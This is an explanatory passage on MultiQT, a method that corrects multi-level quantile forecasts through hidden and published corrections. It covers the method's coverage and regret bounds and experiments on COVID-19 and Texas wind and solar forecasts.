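MultiQT, the multi-level quantile tracker that Ding and colleagues propose, keeps a hidden correction for each level. Each round has three steps:

1. Add the hidden corrections to the base forecasts.
2. Average any forecasts that are in the wrong order, and publish the result.
3. Update the hidden corrections according to whether the outcome was at or below the *published* forecasts.

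In the example, the hidden forecasts on the second day are 105 and 98, so MultiQT publishes 101.5 for both. Demand is 101, which is below both published forecasts, so the hidden forecasts fall to 100 and 94. Sorting would have published 98 as the median and 105 as the other quantile, but the trackers would have updated as if 105 were the median.

Because the hidden corrections are updated using the published forecasts, summing the updates now gives the coverage of those forecasts. At each level, the gap between this coverage and the target is the net change in the hidden correction divided by ηT. We must still show that the hidden corrections stay bounded.

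When two published forecasts are equal, the outcome is on the same side of both. The update then raises the hidden forecast for the higher level, relative to the one for the lower level, by η times the difference between the levels. In the example, the hidden forecasts start 7 loaves out of order and move 1 loaf closer to the right order each day. Ding and colleagues call this property inward flow. It fails if the published quantiles must differ by some minimum distance, and they show that coverage can then fail too.

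The general bound on MultiQT's coverage gap shrinks like 1/√T, or like 1/T if every level starts from the same point forecast. The general bound is very loose. With 23 levels from 0.01 to 0.99 and a step size of a tenth of the largest base error, it is about 103 after 100 weeks, although no coverage gap can exceed 1. The bound for a single tracker with the same step size is 0.11. On short records, the evidence for MultiQT therefore comes from experiments.

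MultiQT also has a regret bound against every fixed set of corrections, including no correction at all. With suitably small steps, its average pinball loss therefore cannot stay above that of the base forecasts in the long run. In the general case, step sizes proportional to T^(−1/3) balance coverage against regret, and the coverage gap and regret bound both shrink at that rate.

### Experiments with several levels

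The COVID-19 experiment used forecasts from 15 teams for 50 states, or 750 series for each horizon from one to four weeks. The series were 68 to 152 weeks long. For the longer horizons, the updates were delayed until the outcomes were known. The step size was a tenth of the 90% quantile of recent absolute errors, with a minimum of 0.1.

Averaged over states, every team's coverage moved closer to the intended levels at every horizon, and most teams ended with an average gap close to zero. The pinball loss hardly changed for most teams and often fell slightly. This is plausible because the expected loss is flat near the true quantile, so correcting a modest bias reduces the loss only slightly.

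The second experiment covered day-ahead forecasts for 264 wind sites and 226 proposed solar sites in Texas, at 99 quantile levels and six hours of the day throughout 2018. The original wind forecasts were generally too high and the solar forecasts too narrow. MultiQT brought coverage close to the intended levels for both and never raised the average pinball loss substantially. It generally reduced the loss by a lot for solar power, because the original forecasts were poorly calibrated.

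MultiQT achieved good coverage, but it targets coverage directly, so pinball loss is the more demanding test. MultiQT did not increase the loss much, and it clearly reduced the loss where the base forecasts were bad.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *A Black-Box Reduction from Regret to Multi-Level Coverage*, show that the hidden-and-published scheme works with any learning method that controls linearized regret. With m levels, their best coverage bounds grow like √(ln m) instead of √m, which for 100 levels means a factor of 2.1 instead of 10. But when they increased the number of levels from 5 to 1,000 on simulated data, the actual errors grew slowly or not at all, so this advantage was not visible.

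They also prove that averaging forecasts that are in the wrong order never increases the unweighted sum of pinball losses. On intervals for Apple's share price at 100 levels, this averaging reduced the weighted interval score of one method, a relative of gradient descent, by 10.9%. The version built on their step-size-free method had the lowest score and gave narrower intervals than MultiQT at every level they compared. Its coverage was slightly more than 3 percentage points off at the lowest targets, so its intervals may be narrower partly because they cover too little.
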